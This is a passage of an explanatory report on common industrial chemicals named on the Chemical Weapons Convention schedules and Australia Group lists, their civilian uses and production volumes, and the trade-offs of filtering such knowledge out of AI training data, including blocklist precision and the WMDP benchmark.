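# Common industrial chemicals on chemical weapons lists, and whether AI models should be made ignorant of them

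## Chemical weapons lists and the removal of knowledge from AI models

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and sets up inspection of the chemical industry. It has three lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps a separate export-control list of precursors, which are starting materials for other chemicals.

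Governments drew up these lists for factory managers, customs officers and inspectors, but AI developers might now use them too. Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to keep knowledge useful for chemical weapons out of their models. To do this, they need a way to tell dangerous text from the rest, and a published list of names appears to provide one.

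But the lists also name chemicals that industry handles every day. Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin, phosphorus trichloride, thiodiglycol and triethanolamine each appear on at least one list, and their uses include mining, farming and the manufacture of plastics, medicines and detergents. A developer could remove all text about listed chemicals, or make an exception for those that industry produces in bulk. It could instead remove only text about weapons, or leave the chemistry in the model and control who can use it. Judging between these options takes some understanding of what the lists are for and how developers remove knowledge from a model.

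### The treaty's three schedules

The CWC calls its lists Schedules 1, 2 and 3. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty, and its *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules identify the chemicals subject to declarations and inspections but do not define chemical weapons. Under the general purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose, not on whether it is on a schedule. A tank of phosgene at a plastics plant is therefore a scheduled chemical but not a weapon.

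Each schedule has its own criteria. Governments must weigh them when they consider a chemical, but they are not a pass-or-fail test.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for that use, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes nerve agents and mustard agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, either because they are toxic themselves or because they are important in making more dangerous chemicals, and that nobody produces in large commercial quantities for peaceful purposes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that some state has produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, along with others that pose a risk through toxicity or as precursors. Unlike those in Schedule 2, these chemicals "may be produced in large commercial quantities for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

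The wording weakens from one schedule to the next. Schedule 1 chemicals pose a "high risk", Schedule 2 chemicals a "significant risk", and Schedule 3 chemicals a "risk". Their toxic properties "would" enable use as a weapon in Schedule 1, "could" in Schedule 2, and "might" in Schedule 3. Expected commercial output increases from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3.

The criterion about large quantities allows for chemicals that have both military and commercial uses. According to a guide from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, armies used phosgene and chloropicrin as weapons in the First World War, and industry now uses them for plastics manufacture and fumigation. A treaty against chemical weapons could hardly ignore them, but controls as tight as those on nerve agents would have stopped their commercial use. Schedule 3 lets governments monitor such chemicals while factories go on making them. A chemical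 on Schedule 3 therefore has some connection with weapons, but it may well be an ordinary commercial product.

The rules for Schedule 3 are correspondingly light. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government must declare any site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the past calendar year, or is expected to in the next. The declaration gives output only in broad bands, the highest being above 100,000 tonnes. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year are open to inspection.

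Even then an inspection is far from certain. OPCW staff choose sites at random, with some weight for geography and for what they know about each site. They give 120 hours' notice, normally stay no more than 24 hours, and may inspect a site under these rules at most twice a year. Each country also has an annual ceiling of three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 declared sites would receive at most eight. (The ceiling covers Schedule 3 sites together with plants that make other organic chemicals.)

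Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration, and in particular that nobody there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. At a phosgene plant, they expect to find phosgene and are concerned with what else might be happening there. For exports to countries outside the treaty, the recipient government must also certify who will use the chemical and for what purpose, and that nobody will pass it on.

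The treaty also makes allowance for products that contain a scheduled chemical only as an ingredient. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempt mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of a Schedule 2 precursor. This exemption covers all six of the industrial chemicals above, so a cleaning product with a little triethanolamine in it does not have to be declared. Text has no equivalent of a concentration limit, and a search for "triethanolamine" finds the label of that cleaning product as well as a page about the pure substance.

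### What the Australia Group list adds

In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used nerve agents and sulfur mustard in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the precursor materials through legal commercial channels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Several governments responded with export controls, and the Australia Group was formed to coordinate them. It now comprises 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026), and some other countries also use its lists.

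The Australia Group keeps five lists. The relevant one here covers chemical weapons precursors, and the others cover equipment, pathogens and toxins. The current version of the precursor list, the Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025), has 91 entries and gives the CWC status of most of them. It includes twelve of the thirteen Schedule 3 precursors in the CWC. Another 25 entries are marked "Not Listed", meaning that no CWC schedule includes them, and the CWC status is blank for the last 26.

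The list extends well beyond the treaty and includes some very common chemicals. Sodium cyanide, hydrogen fluoride, diethylamine and sodium fluoride, which is used in toothpaste, are all on the list but not in the treaty's schedules. A developer who used this list to decide what knowledge to remove would target more chemicals than one who used Schedule 3.

Governments can approve exports of chemicals on the Australia Group's list, but they must review each one. *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) requires them to consider whether the stated use makes sense, what role middlemen play, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. A government refuses the export if it judges that the goods are meant for a weapons programme or that the risk of diversion is significant. Under a catch-all rule, exporters also need permission to ship an unlisted chemical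 if the authorities tell them the shipment may be intended for chemical weapons.

The Australia Group also considers practicality when deciding whether to add or remove an item. It weighs the item's history and potential as a weapon, whether controlling it would actually hinder anyone, and whether governments could enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost. A listing reflects a judgement about what customs services can usefully stop at a border, made without collections of text in mind.

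### Where the six chemicals stand

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists five of the six chemicals in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The sixth, thiodiglycol, is entry 13 in Schedule 2. The Australia Group's precursor list includes only three of the six.

The table uses the OPCW's short codes, which *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals 2022* (OPCW, 2022) explains. The first digit is the schedule, the letter is A for a toxic chemical or B for a precursor, and the last two digits are the entry number.

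| Chemical | CWC schedule and entry | Type of entry | Australia Group precursor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | Schedule 3, entry 1 (3A01) | Toxic chemical | Not named |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Schedule 3, entry 3 (3A03) | Toxic chemical | Not named |
| Chloropicrin | Schedule 3, entry 4 (3A04) | Toxic chemical | Not named |
| Phosphorus trichloride | Schedule 3, entry 6 (3B06) | Precursor | Entry 7 |
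| Triethanolamine | Schedule 3, entry 17 (3B17) | Precursor | Entry 46 |
| Thiodiglycol | Schedule 2, entry 13 (2B13) | Precursor | Entry 1 |

Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chloropicrin have gaps in the last column because the Australia Group's list is for precursors, and the CWC classes these three as toxic chemicals in their own right. Governments can still be concerned about a chemical that isn't on the list. At its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group expressed grave concern at the alleged use of chloropicrin against Ukraine and renewed its call for strict controls on chloropicrin exports.

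Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which is meant for chemicals without large commercial production. In its guide, DFAT describes Schedule 2 chemicals as having no large-scale industrial application, but it also calls thiodiglycol a widely used solvent in inks. A rule that exempted only Schedule 3 chemicals from removal would not cover it.

All six are at least easy to look up, because each entry is one specific chemical with a handful of alternative names. The same is true of all 17 entries in Schedule 3, but many entries in Schedules 1 and 2 cover whole families of related molecules. Governments had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Registry numbers, which chemists use to identify substances, do not fully solve the problem. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals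 and riot control agents* (2024) passes on advice from the organisation's scientific board against relying on them alone. Schedule 3 is therefore the easiest of the three schedules to turn into search terms, and it also contains the most everyday chemicals.

### How developers take knowledge out of a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In training, a program repeatedly feeds it text, has it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Reflection AI trained its Beam model, which has 501.3 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

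A model can explain what phosgene is because safety sheets, textbooks, patents and encyclopaedia articles in its training data mentioned it often enough to shape its predictions. Nobody enters these facts by hand. The knowledge is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with everything else it learned, so there is no entry for phosgene that an engineer could find and delete.

Knowledge removal means keeping such knowledge out of a model or suppressing it. Developers can attempt this before training by filtering, which removes certain documents from the training text. They can also attempt it after training by unlearning, in which they train the finished model further to lower its performance on chosen material, while using other text to keep its performance steady on everything else.

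Filtering training data requires deciding in advance which text is dangerous, and mistakes can be expensive to fix because restoring the text means more training. Unlearning is cheaper to try and easier to adjust, but the model has already learned the material, and traces can remain. Both methods differ from refusal training, which teaches a model not to share knowledge it still has.

Developers commonly use a keyword blocklist or a trained classifier to pick out the documents to filter. A blocklist is a set of words, and a program removes or sets aside any document that contains one of them. This is fast, and anyone can see why a document was dropped. But a blocklist ignores context, so it would flag a first-aid leaflet on phosgene exposure as well as a weapons manual. A classifier is a smaller model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled dangerous or harmless. It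 gives each document a score, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A classifier can take context into account, but it costs more to run and its errors are harder to explain. Developers can also combine the two, using a blocklist to find candidates and a classifier to judge them.

Deciding what text to remove is separate from deciding which tool to use. List-based removal targets any text that names a chemical on a control list, while content-based removal targets text about making or using weapons, whichever chemicals it names. A blocklist suits list-based removal almost perfectly because the control list already supplies the words to block. Content-based removal usually needs a classifier.

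### Counting a filter's mistakes

Filters remove some harmless documents, called false positives, and leave in some dangerous ones, called misses. False positives lower precision, the share of removed documents that were dangerous, and misses lower recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter removed.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents about chemistry, and 10 of them contain weapons instructions. A blocklist removes 200 documents, including 8 of those 10. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Its precision is 8 out of 200, or 4 percent, because the other 192 documents were false positives. A classifier that removes 12 documents, including 6 of the 10, has a lower recall of 60 percent but a higher precision of 50 percent, and it removes only 6 harmless documents.

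Which of these is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive, which the numbers don't measure. The blocklist in this example removed fewer than 2 percent of the harmless documents, yet 96 percent of what it removed was harmless. When real targets are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary text produces far more false positives than correct removals. It also removes a lot of text at the scale of modern training. One token in a thousand from a collection the size of Beam's would be almost 24 billion tokens.

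### WMDP, the usual test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the standard public tool for checking whether filtering or unlearning has worked. It is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it with 4,157 questions, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions leave out sensitive and export-controlled information. They instead cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it, so the test is called a proxy.

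They also meant it as a target for unlearning. The aim is to lower a model's WMDP score without changing its scores on general tests, such as the broad exam-style benchmark MMLU. A low WMDP score alone is little evidence of success, because a model that had forgotten all of chemistry would also do badly on it.

Developers still report results on the test in late 2026. Reflection AI ran the chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, on Beam, a model it released with open weights (parameters that anyone can download). WMDP-Chem has 408 questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25 percent. The questions are grouped under general chemical knowledge, synthesis, procurement, purification, analysis, deployment, bypass mechanisms and miscellaneous. The evaluators counted the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

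Beam scored 62.4 percent, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 percent. The top two models were 0.7 points apart, which is about three questions, so small gaps mean little. Reflection AI cautions that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to make or use a chemical weapon, because the test measures whether a model recognizes facts, not whether it can carry out a task with many steps.

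The filtering that Reflection AI describes dealt with duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and the company leaves detection tailored to particular harms for future models. Beam's fairly low score therefore shouldn't be attributed to knowledge removal. Something else must account for most of the difference, perhaps the mix of training text or the model's size. The WMDP-Chem questions under the first heading on the list also test general chemical knowledge, so when a score falls after filtering or unlearning, part of the drop may come from lost knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

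## What the six chemicals are used for, and how much is made

Some of the six chemicals rarely leave the site where they are made, while others end up in shampoo and ballpoint pens. This difference affects how many people write about each chemical and how many would notice if an AI model had no information about it.

Production figures for these chemicals are hard to find. Companies usually make phosgene and hydrogen cyanide for their own use, so there is often no sale to record. CWC declarations give the output of individual Schedule 3 sites only in broad ranges. Customs records have not helped much either. *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies that have to follow the treaty, lists phosgene and phosphorus trichloride under the same customs code as six other scheduled chemicals, so import and export statistics at the time did not separate them. Customs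 authorities have since split some of the codes for scheduled chemicals. The available figures come from regulators, trade associations and market researchers, and some are decades old.

### Phosgene

Phosgene is an extremely toxic gas, and governments listed it because armies used it in the First World War. Chemical companies now use it mainly to make isocyanates, the reactive ingredients of polyurethane. They also use it to make polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and, in smaller amounts, to make medicines and pesticides.

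Most phosgene is used to make two isocyanates. Methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI) is used mostly in rigid foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. Toluene diisocyanate (TDI) is used in soft foam, packaging and textiles. In a December 2021 market summary, the research company S&P Global put MDI at 55 percent of world phosgene demand, TDI at 27 percent and polycarbonate at 13 percent. All other uses make up the remaining 5 percent or so.

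Phosgene is used to make familiar goods, including upholstered furniture, wall and roof insulation, footwear, medical devices, floor coatings and car interiors, according to *Phosgene*, a page from the American Chemistry Council, the US industry's trade association. S&P Global reports that spandex fibres and electronic components also depend on phosgene, and ties demand to sales of cars, buildings, appliances and furniture.

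Making TDI used 61.7 percent of the phosgene in the United States in 1973, according to the US National Academies, while a form of MDI used 23.6 percent and polycarbonate 3.9 percent. The 2021 figures are for the whole world, so the comparison is rough, but rigid foam for insulation seems to have replaced soft foam as the main reason to make phosgene.

The American Chemistry Council puts US phosgene production at "several million tons", without giving a year. The council is a trade association with some interest in making phosgene look important, but its figure is believable given how much Germany makes. *Rethinking Chlorine* (Schwan, Kleoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 German industry used 820,000 tonnes of chlorine to make phosgene for polyurethanes and another 122,000 tonnes to make it for polycarbonate. Chlorine makes up about 72 percent of phosgene by weight, so Germany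 must have made around 1.3 million tonnes of phosgene that year. US demand in 1978 was about 740,000 tonnes (1,630 million pounds), according to the National Academies.

Neither country is the largest producer. Mainland China accounted for 39 percent of world demand in 2021 and Western Europe for about 21 percent. S&P Global expected world demand to grow by 4.3 percent a year until 2026.

Despite these volumes, few people handle phosgene, because manufacturers make it at the plant that uses it. Those who do are mostly operators, engineers, maintenance crews and safety staff at large chemical sites. It is a serious hazard for them, and *Sustainable Polyurethane Systems* (2026) calls worker safety a critical challenge because the gas can leak.

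Many more people work with the products. According to Schwan and colleagues, large integrated sites in Germany make the isocyanates and supply them to mostly medium-sized companies, which turn them into industrial and consumer goods. A mattress factory or a builder who installs foam insulation therefore depends on phosgene without keeping any on the premises.

The drug and pesticide uses make up a small share of the world total but can be important locally. India has no polycarbonate plant, and Chemical Weekly (2024), an Indian trade magazine, reports that a sizeable part of the country's phosgene goes into smaller-volume chemicals, including ingredients for medicines and farm chemicals. An Indian process chemist might therefore know phosgene mainly from its use in making medicines.

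Industry would like to stop using phosgene and has begun to do so for polycarbonate. Replacing it is harder for polyurethane, which is made from isocyanates. Industrial production of isocyanates still relies almost entirely on phosgene, according to *Pincer Nickel(II) Catalyzed Oxidative Carbonylation of Amines* (2026), a paper on one possible replacement. As of 2024, Schwan and colleagues had found no public information about even a pilot project for phosgene-free isocyanates, so engineers will probably need to know about phosgene for many years.

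### Hydrogen cyanide

Hydrogen cyanide is a volatile, extremely toxic liquid. Governments listed it because armies have used its vapour as a weapon. Manufacturers use it to make nylon, acrylic plastics and sodium cyanide for gold mines.

The most detailed breakdown available covers US consumption in 1998. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2000) published these estimates, which it took from a trade journal. The table converts them from pounds to tonnes.

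| Use of hydrogen cyanide | US consumption in 1998, tonnes | Share | Main end products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiponitrile | 268,000 | 41% | Nylon fibre and plastic |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 209,000 | 32% | Acrylic plastics, resins and protective coatings |
| Sodium cyanide | 92,000 | 14% | Gold extraction, electroplating |
| Other | 85,000 | 13% | Various |
| Total | 653,000 | 100% | |

Nylon and acrylics together accounted for almost three quarters of the total. The tonnages may have changed a good deal since 1998, but the pattern seems to have lasted. In a November 2020 summary, S&P Global described adiponitrile as the main use worldwide over the previous decade. It also listed smaller products separately, among them methionine, an amino acid used in animal feed, and chelating agents, which bind metals and go into detergents.

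Making acrylics may eventually require less hydrogen cyanide. Three manufacturers have developed ways to make the main acrylic ingredient without it, partly because it is dangerous to handle. According to S&P Global, the new plants are extremely expensive to build, which may slow the change.

Hydrogen cyanide is very difficult to transport and store. Companies make and use most of it on the same site and keep stocks to a minimum, and S&P Global found no international trade in it. As with phosgene, a fairly small group of workers handle it, at chemical plants where monitoring systems are compulsory.

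Sodium cyanide is a solid that companies can ship and store, so a much wider group of workers can use cyanide chemistry. About 80 percent of the world's sodium cyanide goes into processing gold and silver, according to an April 2024 summary from S&P Global, and in North America the share is close to 90 percent. According to the EPA document, gold extraction used 93 percent of the sodium cyanide in the United States in the late 1990s, or 130 million pounds (about 59,000 tonnes), so mining's share has hardly changed in 25 years.

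Gold extraction is the main use of sodium cyanide in the Americas, Australia, Africa and Southeast Asia. In mainland China, Japan and Europe, more of it goes to chemical manufacturers, some of which have no local supply of hydrogen cyanide. Demand from mines follows the gold price, which reached a record at the end of 2023.

Orica, a large producer of sodium cyanide, reports that most gold mining operations use the chemical and that mines have used it for more than a century. The company also runs safety training for mine sites and a 24-hour emergency service. Metallurgists, plant operators, lorry drivers, mine medics and environmental inspectors need to know how cyanide behaves, though none of them works in a chemical factory. Firefighters and emergency doctors need to know about hydrogen cyanide because burning plastics and fabrics release it in smoke.

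### Chloropicrin

Chloropicrin is a liquid whose poisonous vapour severely irritates the eyes and lungs. Governments listed it because armies used it in the First World War. Its main civilian use is in farming, where growers treat soil with it before planting to kill fungi, worms and other organisms that attack roots.

Soil fumigation with chloropicrin is most common for valuable crops that farmers grow on the same land year after year, such as strawberries and tomatoes, because soil diseases build up there. Fumigation companies also add a little chloropicrin to some odourless fumigants as a warning, because people notice the irritation before they have breathed in much of the other gas.

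Factories use up phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as ingredients, whereas chloropicrin is a finished product that is applied in open fields, often near houses and roads. The people who deal with it include licensed applicators, farm workers, agricultural advisers, pesticide regulators and local health officials who take calls from neighbours. Many of them have no training in chemistry. They read about chloropicrin mostly in product labels, farm advice and safety rules, which use its name constantly.

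How much chloropicrin growers need depends on how much land they treat, which crops they grow, and what regulators allow. Its use is therefore likely to be concentrated in a few farming districts, whereas demand for phosgene rises and falls with the whole economy.

### Phosphorus trichloride

Phosphorus trichloride is a fuming, corrosive liquid that governments listed because it is a precursor of nerve agents. Manufacturers use it to make a range of phosphorus compounds, which go into herbicides, including some of the world's glyphosate, and into flame retardants for foams, textiles and plastics.

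They are also used to make additives for plastics. Many plastics would discolour or turn brittle during melting and shaping, or later in sunlight, and small amounts of phosphorus-based stabilizer help prevent this. Other products include lubricant additives and chemicals that stop scale from forming in boilers and cooling systems.

The treaty's lists show how much this industry overlaps with weapons chemistry. Seven of the 13 precursors in the Schedule 3 chart of the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* contain phosphorus. A company that makes plastics additives or pesticides may well handle several of them, and phosphorus trichloride is a common starting point.

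Phosphorus trichloride is also part of the much larger chlorine industry. Schwan and colleagues give it as an example of an inorganic material that depends on chlorine chemistry. They say 86 percent of farm chemicals contain chlorine or need chlorine-derived chemicals to make. Phosphorus trichloride accounts for only part of that share, but the figure gives some idea of how much pesticide production depends on a few reactive chlorine compounds.

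Chemical plant workers, transport crews and emergency services come into contact with phosphorus trichloride, though consumers do not. These workers must know that it reacts violently with water and gives off corrosive fumes. Firefighters who know only that a tanker contains "a phosphorus compound" could make a spill much worse by hosing it down.

### Thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is a thick, colourless liquid that governments listed because it is a precursor of sulfur mustard. Textile printers and paper manufacturers use it to dissolve dyes, and rubber manufacturers use it to soften special rubbers, according to an EPA toxicity review.

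Haz-Map's *Thiodiglycol*, an entry in a database on workplace hazards, adds ballpoint pen ink, paints, lacquers, varnishes and several uses in the polymer industry. It also lists cosmetics as a possible use. Most of these are small uses in large industries. For example, textile printers need some thiodiglycol for certain dyes, and pen makers need a little for some inks.

Thiodiglycol is not very poisonous. *Toxicity assessment of thiodiglycol* (2005) reports that the oral dose that killed half of the rats was above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The figure for table salt is about 3,000. The paper also reports mild skin irritation and moderate eye irritation. The EPA review found no occupational exposure standards for the chemical, which suggests that regulators have not seen it as a pressing danger to workers.

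Descriptions of thiodiglycol vary widely by source. IPCS INCHEM's *Thiodiglycol*, a 2001 monograph for poisons centres, describes it as a mustard precursor and lists no industrial use. The only workers the monograph identifies as exposed are those in factories that make sulfur mustard. Someone who read nothing else would take thiodiglycol for a weapons chemical, though a dye manufacturer's catalogue would describe it as a solvent.

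The body turns sulfur mustard into thiodiglycol and other compounds, and researchers have tested for thiodiglycol in the urine of people who may have been victims of mustard attacks. The test needs care because healthy people also have traces of thiodiglycol in their urine. Some text that mentions the chemical alongside mustard gas is therefore about treating victims or establishing that an attack took place.

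The only specific production figure comes from *Thiodiglycol Global Market Insights 2025* (2025), by the market-research firm MarketPublishers, which gives the capacity of one Chinese plant as 1,300 tons a year. This is capacity, not output, and other companies also make thiodiglycol, so the figure shows only the scale on which one producer works.

### Triethanolamine

Triethanolamine is a thick, colourless to pale yellow liquid that mixes with water. Governments listed it because it can be used to make a nitrogen mustard. It is by far the most ordinary of the six, because many products need something that helps oil and water mix, controls acidity or protects metal from corrosion.

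Portfolio PPlus' *Triethanolamine*, a chemical database entry, lists cosmetics, cleaning products and cement as typical uses of triethanolamine. In cosmetics and cleaning products, it keeps creams and liquids from separating and holds their acidity steady. In cement production, a small amount makes it easier to grind the hard lumps from the kiln into powder. *Triethanolamine 99* (2023), a safety data sheet, includes cement grinding among the recommended uses, along with cleaning agents and other consumer uses. Brenntag's *Triethanolamine* product page also lists metalworking, water treatment and textile processing.

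In medicines and cosmetics, triethanolamine is often called trolamine. It is used in creams for burns and sore muscles. People who know it by that name may not know that it is on a treaty's list, and they don't need to know that for their purposes.

Cosmetic chemists, cement workers, machinists, cleaners and pharmacists all come across it, as do people who use some shampoos. Most of them handle mixtures that contain only a few percent of it.

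The best production figure is for the ethanolamines, a family made up of triethanolamine, monoethanolamine and diethanolamine. According to S&P Global (2024), world demand for them was about 2.0 million tonnes in 2023 and was expected to grow by 2 to 3 percent a year. Monoethanolamine and diethanolamine have large markets of their own, so triethanolamine's share must be well below 2.0 million tonnes, but a tenth of the total would still be 200,000 tonnes.

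### How the six compare

The available figures for volume come from different years and places and measure different things, so they can show only rough differences in scale.

| Chemical | Figure | Year and place | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | About 1.3 million tonnes | 2017, Germany | Production, estimated from the chlorine use that Schwan and colleagues report |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 653,000 tonnes | 1998, United States | Consumption, from EPA |
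| Triethanolamine | Part of 2.0 million tonnes | 2023, world | Demand for all ethanolamines, from S&P Global |
| Thiodiglycol | 1,300 tons | 2025, China | Yearly capacity of one plant, from MarketPublishers |

Chloropicrin and phosphorus trichloride are both in Schedule 3, which includes chemicals ranging from niche pesticides to bulk plastics ingredients, so their listing alone does not show how much of each is made.

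The gap between thiodiglycol and the other chemicals is too wide to be explained by the problems in these figures. German phosgene production was about a thousand times the capacity of that one thiodiglycol plant. Ten such plants at full capacity would produce only about 1 percent as much thiodiglycol as Germany produced phosgene.

Yet some official lists do count thiodiglycol as a high-volume chemical. ContaminantDB's *2,2'-Thiobisethanol* (2016), which uses another name for thiodiglycol, records it on the high-production-volume lists of both the EPA and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Both lists had low thresholds. The OECD's was 1,000 tonnes a year in any one member country, and the EPA's was a million pounds, or about 450 tonnes. Regulators drew up the lists to decide which chemicals to check for health and environmental hazards, and a thousand tonnes a year is enough to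 justify a check.

The label also covers chemicals produced in very different amounts. The OECD's *SIDS Initial Assessment Profiles* (2012), which collect results from its high-volume programme, include glyoxal, a disinfectant ingredient with world production of 120,000 to 170,000 tonnes a year. They also include 1,2-epoxybutane, whose only known producer in the European Union made between 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes in 1999.

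The CWC uses a different standard and lists thiodiglycol in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that are not produced in large commercial quantities. *Toxicity assessment of thiodiglycol* describes commercial use of Schedule 2 chemicals as "low to moderate".

The treaty's description fits thiodiglycol better. It is a speciality chemical with many small uses, made in much smaller amounts than phosgene or triethanolamine. It still matters to people who print textiles or make ink, and the OPCW notes that Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals can have important scientific and economic uses. But anyone who wants to keep thiodiglycol in a model's training text would have to argue from those uses, because the amount produced would not justify an exception.

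The six chemicals group differently by toxicity, and those made in the largest volumes include both a lethal gas and a cosmetics ingredient. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide can kill in small amounts, and chloropicrin is dangerous to breathe. Phosphorus trichloride is listed only as a precursor, but splashes or fumes can severely injure workers. Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine are mild by comparison, and manufacturers use triethanolamine in skin products.

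The six also differ in whether the chemical reaches the customer. Factories use up phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride when they make other products. Schwan and colleagues point out that polyurethane contains no chlorine, even though manufacturers need a chlorine compound to make it. There is therefore no reason to list phosgene on a sofa's label, however much was used to make the foam. But a shampoo's label does list triethanolamine, and a farm supplier's leaflet names chloropicrin.

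Production volume is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary text mentions a chemical. Millions of products depend on phosgene, but writing about it is likely to be concentrated in engineering documents, patents, safety material and history. Triethanolamine appears in ingredient lists, beauty advice, cement brochures and pharmacy leaflets, mostly in a few words with no discussion of chemistry. Filtering out text about triethanolamine would remove a lot of writing by people who have never heard of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while filtering out text about phosgene would mainly affect specialists.

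## The case for removing everything on the lists

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed deleting all text about Schedule 3 chemicals from a model's training data. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers spent 2025 studying what AI means for the treaty. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations, none of which is to remove training text. For chemistry software, the report discusses checking who the users are, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals with filters, and testing for dangerous abilities before release.

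The arguments for removing everything on the lists add up to a serious case. Researchers have made most of them separately, usually about biology or about models that anyone can download.

### What a list offers a developer

The schedules are public, and the 193 countries in the treaty have accepted them. Official copies such as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 1 Chemicals* give registry numbers beside the names of specific chemicals. A developer that used the schedules would not have to write its own definition of a dangerous chemical or defend it to customers who disagreed.

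Deciding what to remove is one of the harder parts of filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public experiment on filtering out dangerous knowledge, notes that attempts to draw a precise boundary usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. The experiment avoided this problem by using an existing test as its target. A treaty list would give developers a similar ready-made target in chemistry.

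With a list, the developer also doesn't have to judge intent. The general purpose criterion depends on intent, which a developer can seldom determine from a document. A patent on phosgene equipment, for example, doesn't show what its reader plans to do. List-based removal would treat the patent, a safety sheet and a weapons manual alike. This is crude but consistent, because two companies that applied the same matching rule to the same text would delete the same documents.

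A consistent filter is easier to audit. By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter training data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. With a list, an auditor could search the training text for the listed names and count how many remained. Auditing a classifier would require the classifier itself, its threshold and some agreement on whether its labels were right.

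Changes to the lists are public too. The treaty's members approved additions to Schedule 1 in November 2019. The additions took effect in June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, a reference site on control lists, so a developer would have had six months to update its filter.

Finally, matching names takes very little computation. It can run on ordinary processors and splits easily across many machines. Even the most elaborate filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which added a classifier, increased training computation by only 0.83 percent. That figure leaves out the word matching because the computation it required was negligible.

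### Why published weights change the balance

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control it would have by running the model on its own servers, where it can screen requests, suspend accounts and correct mistakes after release. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further or run it without the company's filters, and the company cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the experiment it led, argues that developers should therefore start with the training data. A model is unlikely to be much help with something it never learned, even if it never refuses a request.

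If a filter misses a document with weapons instructions, every copy of the model may permanently retain some of that knowledge. Deleting a harmless document about polyurethane makes the model answer a few questions less well, but users can look up what it lacks. A developer who considers a miss a thousand times worse than a wrongful deletion could reasonably delete several hundred safety sheets to catch one weapons document.

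But the argument from open weights only applies to text that might contain something dangerous. If a filter misses a shampoo label, that does no harm, however many copies of the model exist. So the argument supports a broad filter around weapons topics more clearly than it supports deleting every mention of triethanolamine. It is also weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, although O'Brien and colleagues think filtering can add useful protection there too.

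### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

Much of the case depends on over-removal doing little harm to the model, and the best evidence for that comes from biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They gave the models the same design and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, but filtered the text in different ways to remove the knowledge that the biology part of WMDP tests.

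A language model extracted technical terms for a blocklist from 15,231 papers on topics related to biological threats, then checked each term again. A term stayed on the list only if those papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. The filter acted only on documents that contained two or more of them.

The strictest version deleted every document that the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42 percent (about 34.5 million) of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of training, and 9.36 percent of the documents in a shorter final stage that had more scientific text. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could restore them.

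On a test set that mixed scientific papers with web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were real targets. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web text. The researchers used a language model to label about 75,000 flagged web documents, and it classified only 8,538, about 11 percent, as real targets. If that sample was typical, around 30 million of the 34.5 million deleted web documents were harmless.

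The models hardly suffered. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Filtering | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
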